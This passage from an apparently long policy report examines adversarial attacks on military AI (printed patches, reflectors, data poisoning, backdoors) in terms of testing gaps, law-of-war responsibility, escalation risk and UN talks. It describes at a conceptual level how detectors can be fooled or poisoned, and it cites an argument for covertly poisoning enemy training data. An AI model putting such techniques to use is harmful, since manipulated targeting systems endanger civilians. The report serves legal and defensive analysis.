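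The clearest explanation is that governments wrote the principles before anyone had the test methods. The British ministry says so in its cover note. The US directive shows the same problem. It requires officials to write "concrete, testable requirements" for all the parts of a weapon that are not AI. For the AI, it calls for testable requirements that would implement the department's ethical principles, such as reliability. Those principles call for testing but don't provide a test method.

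Secrecy makes the gap hard for outsiders to judge. According to *Supporting Resources*, a web page for teams developing British military AI, the second part of JSP 936, which contains a toolkit for assessing risks, is not available to the public. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, describes new US targeting doctrine from April 2026 that is unclassified but unreleased. The newest public version dates from 2018. Pass marks may therefore exist in documents that outsiders can't read. Ministries have good reason to keep the numbers secret, because an enemy who knows that a detector must resist patches up to one metre wide can print a larger one. But a ministry could disclose that it has a pass mark and that someone independent checks it.

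Procurement may also be moving faster than testing, although this is more a concern for the next few years than an explanation of the past. On 30 September 2026 Hegseth created Project Agincourt, which is to lead to a new command for autonomous warfare by October 2027. The National Law Review reports that the US Army wants to speed up the fielding of autonomous combat vehicles, reconnaissance systems and other equipment by fiscal year 2028, which begins in October 2027. Kitware's two-year SABER contract runs until about May 2028, so the army may have to choose some designs before the main public programme for attacking such systems has finished.

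The project's leaders deny that moving faster means gathering less evidence. In an October letter quoted in MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare*, they wrote that "competitions, exercises and combat performance" would determine which systems the military buys in quantity. These could be better tests than any paper assessment if someone in the competition tries to deceive the AI. The letter doesn't specify when operational testing will begin. Good combat performance is also weak evidence that a system has no backdoor or can resist a carefully prepared adversarial patch, because an enemy may save those for a more important battle.

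### The case for relying on existing rules

The opposite view is that new rules are less urgent because an enemy often has better options than these attacks. Zhang and colleagues found that, for this reason, attacks meant to hide objects pose less risk to US forces than the research implies, since the alternatives are often cheaper and more effective. If that is right, a test budget would be better spent on testing against ordinary decoys, camouflage and jamming. Later radar and radio experiments have weakened the technical part of this argument but not the practical part, because most gave the attacker detailed knowledge of the model or a position only metres from the receiver.

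The Atlantic Council's *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare*, a study prepared with NATO's Office of the Chief Scientist, argues that the vulnerabilities military AI creates are the same in kind as existing cyber risks, but that their consequences differ because commanders may come to depend on the systems that an enemy corrupts. The study also considers people more vulnerable than data, algorithms or computers. It recommends that NATO practise using secondary systems, which would help regardless of why the main system failed. Its evidence comes from interviews, an off-the-record workshop and scenarios, so it is more useful for identifying priorities than for showing whether a particular rule would stop a particular attack.

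A simple way to check the argument is to ask which existing rule would catch each type of attack.

| Attack | Existing protection | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Altering data on a military network | Cybersecurity testing | Subtle changes by an insider |
| Sending false radio or radar signals | Electronic-warfare testing | Weak signals optimised against one model |
| Poisoning a public dataset | Supply-chain checks | Data altered before anyone recorded it |
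| Placing a patch, reflector or written sign | Realistic operational tests | Any of them, if testers leave it out |

Existing rules therefore cover much of the need, as the Atlantic Council's view would suggest, except for objects that an attacker places in the scene. The attacker doesn't break into a network or transmit a signal, so cybersecurity and electronic-warfare specialists have no obvious reason to look for such objects. US testers already have the authority to include them in tests. A one-line requirement to include them or explain in writing why not would close most of the gap without a new body of law.

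Electronic warfare also suggests aiming for quick recovery rather than perfect resistance. Zhang and colleagues point out that both sides in the Second World War kept defeating each other's radios and radars, and that the advantage went to the side that was faster to recognise that a device had been beaten, withdraw it and issue a replacement. The US directive reflects this lesson. It requires tests to confirm that engineers can rapidly reprogram a weapon's autonomy software on new data, and monitoring for changes in the data a weapon receives, but it sets no time limit for either.

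Noticing the attack is likely to be the slowest step. The RAND team called the time this takes "highly variable" because it depends on luck, spot checks and statistical alerts. If a hidden truck appears in ten images a day and analysts recheck one in every 1,000 images the software has marked as empty, they will see the truck once every 100 days on average. If they recheck one in 100, the average wait falls to ten days. A minimum rate of spot checks would be easy to write into a rule and to audit, and the checks would reveal a detector's ordinary mistakes as well as those an enemy had caused.

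## International law and the risk of escalation

National rules mainly cover how armed forces protect their own AI, but international law must also address the side that deceives it. If an army prints a pattern on the roof of a supply truck that makes an enemy drone label the truck a civilian car and fly on, the disguise is probably lawful. Putting a similar pattern on civilian vans, causing the drone to label them military trucks and fire, may be a war crime, but lawyers disagree about when it is one and who is responsible for the deaths.

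In *Is wearing these sunglasses an attack?*, Kwik (2024) works through cases like these. No treaty deals with them directly, so he relies mostly on general rules in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on the conduct of war.

### Hiding a military vehicle

Article 37 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions permits ruses such as camouflage, decoys and false information, as long as they break no other rule of the law of war. It forbids killing, injuring or capturing an enemy by perfidy, which means pretending to have legal protection in order to betray the enemy's trust. For example, a soldier who poses as a civilian to get close enough to shoot an enemy commits perfidy.

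A pattern that makes a detector miss a military truck altogether resembles camouflage. It is harder to classify a pattern that gets the truck labelled "civilian car", because civilians have legal protection. Kwik argues that this isn't perfidy if only software is involved, because the rule concerns a person's trust and a machine follows its programming. The case for perfidy is stronger if an operator sees the label and calls off a strike. Kwik accepts that others could treat the software as an extension of the people who use it.

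A good argument for the other view is that perfidy is dangerous because soldiers who have met combatants posing as civilians start to distrust real civilians. An army that learns its drones are labeling enemy trucks as civilian cars has the same reason to make the drones ignore that label.

Even then, Article 37 applies only if the deception leads to someone being killed, injured or captured. A crew that uses the false label only to deliver ammunition doesn't break it, but a crew that uses the label to approach an enemy post and open fire might. Intent matters as well. The people who print the pattern usually can't see the enemy's software, so they may not know whether it will identify the vehicle as a civilian car or fail to detect it. Kwik thinks intent to abuse the law would be easier to show if they had designed the pattern to produce a protected label.

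A pattern could also make a detector report dozens of imaginary civilians beside an arms depot, so that software designed to avoid excessive casualties cancels the strike. Using real civilians to prevent a strike is illegal human shielding. Kwik's first instinct is that using imaginary ones is not shielding, because nobody is in danger, but he thinks lawyers could reasonably argue either side.

### When a deception counts as an attack

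The protocol defines an attack as an act of violence against the enemy. Whoever carries one out must check that the target is military, take feasible precautions, and call the attack off if the expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the military gain. A side that only deceives the enemy must still take constant care to spare civilians, but it doesn't have to weigh their likely losses against its own advantage.

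Lawyers have already had to decide when a cyber operation is an attack, even though computer code, like a printed pattern, isn't violent in itself. The Tallinn Manual 2.0, a non-binding guide by legal experts, counts a cyber operation as an attack if it can be expected to cause injury, death or physical damage. By that test, using a printed pattern to hide a truck from a drone is not an attack, because it makes the drone less likely to fire.

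Kwik notes that, on a broader view, a severe enough loss of detection could qualify as an attack even though nothing breaks. This view draws on Melzer's 2011 paper for the UN's disarmament research institute, which included in "hostilities" any act designed to harm the enemy by directly impairing its military operations. But it takes an extra step, because not all hostilities are attacks. A scout who radios in an enemy position, for example, takes part in hostilities without attacking anyone. The dispute matters little in practice for the truck, because hiding it adds little risk to civilians.

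In the case of the vans, people die, and the question is who carried out the attack. The Oslo Manual of 2020, another non-binding expert text, covers an intruder who interferes with a weapon without fully controlling it. The table shows who has the attacker's duties when the manual's approach and Kwik's are applied to the person who made the pattern.

| What the maker wants or knows | Oslo Manual | Kwik |
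|---|---|---|
| Chooses what the drone will hit | Maker | Maker |
| Wants it to hit civilians or fire indiscriminately | Maker | Maker |
| Expects indiscriminate fire but doesn't seek it | Drone's operator | Maker |
| Can't tell what will happen | Not covered | Drone's operator |

Boothby, one of the main contributors to the Tallinn Manual, takes a view closer to the Oslo Manual's. A defender who diverts violence from its target without choosing a new one is making what he calls a "parry", and the side that fired keeps the attacker's duties. During the Second World War, British false intelligence led Germany to bomb civilian neighbourhoods by mistake. This looks like a parry, because the British presumably wanted to protect the real targets rather than destroy homes.

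Kwik goes further because even a careful operator often can't recognise a pattern before the drone fires. If only the operator has the attacker's duties, nobody may be able to protect the people in the vans. This is persuasive, but a legal standard based on what the maker could foresee also gives the maker a reason not to try the pattern on pictures of vans. The trial would show that the pattern endangers civilians, and a team that skips it can claim it didn't foresee the danger. Kwik's framework does cover recklessness, but this would be hard to prove without a duty to test the pattern first.

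Kwik considers data poisoning less likely than a backdoor to count as an attack under international law, because months may pass before anyone uses the poisoned model, and the attacker can't estimate civilian losses on unknown missions. With a backdoor, the attacker chooses when to trigger it.

*Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon* (2025), a post on the website of the Lieber Institute, West Point's law-of-war institute, argues that the United States should poison its enemies' training data through covert action under Title 50 of the US Code. Authority under US law would not settle whether such an operation was an attack under international law. The operation might also have wider effects than planned. Homeland Security News Wire warns that corrupting data to fool a targeting system could cause economic losses, civilian harm and escalation.

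### Who answers for the victims

One side's violations don't release the other from the law, so even if the maker of the pattern counts as the attacker, the drone operator's side still has to monitor its drones, intervene when they behave dangerously, and make them resistant to manipulation. Kwik limits this to manipulation that the operator's side could have foreseen and identified. An army that ignored published research on patches might therefore share the blame, while one deceived by a well-hidden backdoor might not. Criminal guilt is separate and usually requires proof of what a particular person knew or intended.

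Kwik suggests inferring intent from the design of the attack. A backdoor that makes drones fire on one kind of vehicle, for example, is unlikely to be an accident. But the operator's side holds the drone's records and has a motive to blame the enemy for its own mistake. Whoever made an adversarial pattern can also remove it from the vehicles before investigators arrive. Kwik concedes that his framework will mostly help combatants who want to obey the law. According to the Oslo Manual, when two sides contest control of a weapon, responsibility "may be impossible to attribute to either".

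### What a weapons review must consider

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires a state that develops, buys or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would forbid its use in some or all circumstances. The United States hasn't joined the protocol but reviews weapons under its own rules. The article doesn't mention manipulation by an enemy, and lawyers generally read it as covering a weapon's normal, expected use, not every possible misuse.

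Enemy interference is part of normal use in war, so a weapons review that assumed there would be none would be incomplete. Boothby argues that the duties to take constant care and to avoid indiscriminate attacks require armed forces to do everything feasible to protect weapons against known kinds of cyber interference that would make them indiscriminate. Kwik thinks they should ideally do this during the weapons review. By 2026, researchers had published so many experiments on attacks using patches, reflectors and written signs that a reviewer could hardly call such attacks unforeseeable.

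A state's review of a weapon can miss a backdoor, as ordinary tests do. Kwik would judge a state that approved a poisoned model in good faith less harshly than one that recklessly approved a model built on unsafe data. Commanders may rely on the review, but must stay alert for signs that a weapon has been compromised.

Article 36 also covers new "means or methods" of warfare. If putting a pattern on the vans is an attack, the side that made the pattern arguably has to review it too.

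### RAND Europe's scenarios

When a model fails during a crisis, the government that relies on it may suspect that a rival caused the failure. *Adversarial artificial intelligence* (2026), a study by RAND Europe for the British foreign ministry, examines how attacks on military AI could affect strategic stability. A companion RAND study, *Future C2 and Counter-C2 systems* (2026), defines strategic stability as a condition in which no state believes it can gain a decisive advantage through force, including by striking first or escalating a conflict.

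The researchers analysed five scenarios to illustrate the range of possible consequences. RAND's summary gives the findings but doesn't describe the scenarios. Scenarios can show how an attack on a model might lead to a wider conflict, but they don't measure how likely that is.

One finding is that Britain's defence becomes less credible to allies and enemies if they think its AI is vulnerable, whether or not it is. A rival that had read only about the successful patch trials might overestimate its chance of hiding an invasion force. An earlier paper, RAND (2020), also warned that the perceived potential of AI could affect deterrence even if the capability didn't exist. Many of the experts it drew on feared that an enemy could poison training data or manipulate inputs.

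RAND also finds that attacks on AI may shift the balance towards the offence. Saltini gives two reasons: attacking an AI system often takes less expertise and money than building one, and making a system more resistant often reduces its performance. Zhang and colleagues' doubts about hiding attacks suggest otherwise. Even if AI models are easier to attack than to defend, this would not necessarily help a country that invades another. An invader could use patterns to conceal its tanks from the defender's drones, but the defender could do the same. Such attacks would do more harm to the side that relies more on AI, which could be the invader.

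RAND found that cheaper technology gives non-state groups more power and makes it harder to identify an attacker. This is plausible for attacks that use printed signs, which anybody can make, but less plausible for attacks that cancel a radar echo. A militia's sign could still cause a crisis between two states if one of them blamed the other.

The most serious risk is nuclear escalation. Many states use some of the same satellites, radars and communication links for conventional and nuclear forces. An enemy might corrupt a satellite's data just to hide a convoy, but the state that owns the satellite could see this as preparation for a nuclear strike. SIPRI (2025), a Swedish peace research institute, argued that AI outside nuclear systems can also influence nuclear escalation. Such AI may give leaders less time to decide, and an opaque recommendation may push them towards acting.

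### Telling an attack from a malfunction

RAND warns that states may misjudge one another because an attack on a model can look like an ordinary failure. The Atlantic Council's study reached a similar conclusion. A simple calculation shows how much depends on the circumstances. Let a be the chance, in officials' judgement, that a rival is attacking the model this week, s the chance that an attack makes it fail, and m the chance that it fails without one. If the model fails, the chance that a rival caused it is:

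a · s / (a · s + (1 − a) · m)

Suppose an attack would make the model fail 80 percent of the time, and the model fails by itself 2 percent of the time. In a quiet week, officials put the chance of an attack at 1 percent, and a failure is 29 percent likely to be the result of one. In a crisis they put the chance at 10 percent, and the same failure is 82 percent likely to be the result of an attack. If the model actually fails by itself 20 percent of the time, the crisis figure drops to 31 percent. A government that overestimates its model's reliability will therefore blame rivals too often. The false report on the Chinese vessel shows that serious errors can occur without an attack.

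An Atlantic Council workshop considered a hypothetical mass attack by AI-enabled drones in the Baltic region. Participants preferred to respond with diplomacy and electronic warfare, followed by kinetic strikes, cyber operations and directed-energy weapons such as lasers. They regarded a nuclear explosion meant to disable electronics as highly escalatory and politically unacceptable for NATO. The study concluded that how far a conflict escalates depends on damage and casualties, not on whether the weapon uses AI.

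This doesn't contradict RAND. Corrupting a model might provoke little response if it damages nothing, but it could provoke a large one if the model sends a missile into a row of vans. The exercise also concerned an attack that used AI, not an attack on AI, so participants already knew they had been attacked, whereas RAND is concerned with what leaders do when they don't know that.

### What the United Nations has agreed

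UN texts cover human control of AI much more than they cover deceiving it. The clearest exception is a non-binding principle from a UN expert group in 2019, which holds that states developing or acquiring autonomous weapons should consider safeguards against hacking and false data. The principle applies to the weapon's owner and doesn't cover what an enemy may do to the weapon.

In December 2025 the General Assembly adopted a resolution on military AI that set up informal discussions in Geneva. The vote was 167 to 5, with 5 abstentions. Another resolution, on nuclear command systems, passed by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. Six of the nine nuclear-armed states, including Britain, voted against it. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* summarises the nuclear resolution as a demand for human control and oversight and doesn't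 mention attacks on the AI. Human control offers limited protection against such attacks, because a leader with full control over a launch decision may still receive a false warning.

Hürriyet Daily News' *UN chief urges 'action' to rein in 'merciless' autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that 163 states supported a resolution in October 2026 calling for negotiations on autonomous weapons. The United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea voted against it. The subject then went to a Geneva conference of the 128 states in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, any of which can block a decision.

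That conference ended on 21 November with an agreement to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* reports that the agreement does not settle whether the accord would be binding. The conference's chair said the next two years would help determine which autonomous weapons to ban and which to regulate, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026). Neither account mentions manipulated sensors or training data. States also failed to review how well they were carrying out the convention, which the UN's disarmament chief called "very unfortunate", according to Africanews' *Nations agree to further talks on regulating AI 'killer robots and drones'* (2026).

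Other forums have left the same gap. In November, a General Assembly committee voted 79 to 57 for a Russian-drafted resolution on AI that explicitly excludes military uses, according to CNews' *Россия добилась принятия в ООН своей резолюции о развитии ИИ* (2026). The summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which began in 2023, produce voluntary statements that deal mainly with how states use their own AI. PressAfrik's *Guerre numérique et IA militaire* reports that the next summit is in Nairobi in April 2027 and that the United States considers the UN the wrong place to discuss military "superintelligence". The Nairobi summit may therefore be a more realistic place than the UN to raise deliberate manipulation.

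### Incident sharing, red lines and crisis channels

RAND wants governments to share information about attacks with allies and to review serious incidents afterwards. This looks like its most practical proposal. If three allies use the same detector and one discovers a pattern that defeats it, the other two can retrain before they meet the pattern in combat. They would have to limit what they shared, because an enemy could learn what works from a leaked report. Allies should also share reports of ordinary failures, which would give them a better estimate of m and make them less likely to mistake a malfunction for an attack.

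Red lines are harder to apply. A state could announce that it would treat interference with its nuclear warning systems as a grave act, but a rival may not know which satellites serve that purpose, and telling the rival would help it choose targets. The Atlantic Council recommends that NATO keep its sensitive AI opaque to enemies, which makes the problem worse. A red line could instead be defined by a result, such as a false warning of a missile launch, so the state would not need to identify its satellites.

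The Atlantic Council also advises NATO to agree on what would trigger a response and to delegate authority in advance for decisions that commanders must make quickly. This could prevent paralysis, but it leaves less time to find out whether a failure was an attack.

RAND's proposal for communication channels with rivals addresses that problem, but a denial alone would achieve little. If an innocent government always denies an attack and a guilty one denies it 90 percent of the time, a denial in the crisis example only lowers the chance that the rival was responsible from 82 to 80 percent. A channel would be more useful if the two sides had agreed beforehand what evidence they would exchange, such as the position of a suspected jamming aircraft, and how long each would wait for it before acting.
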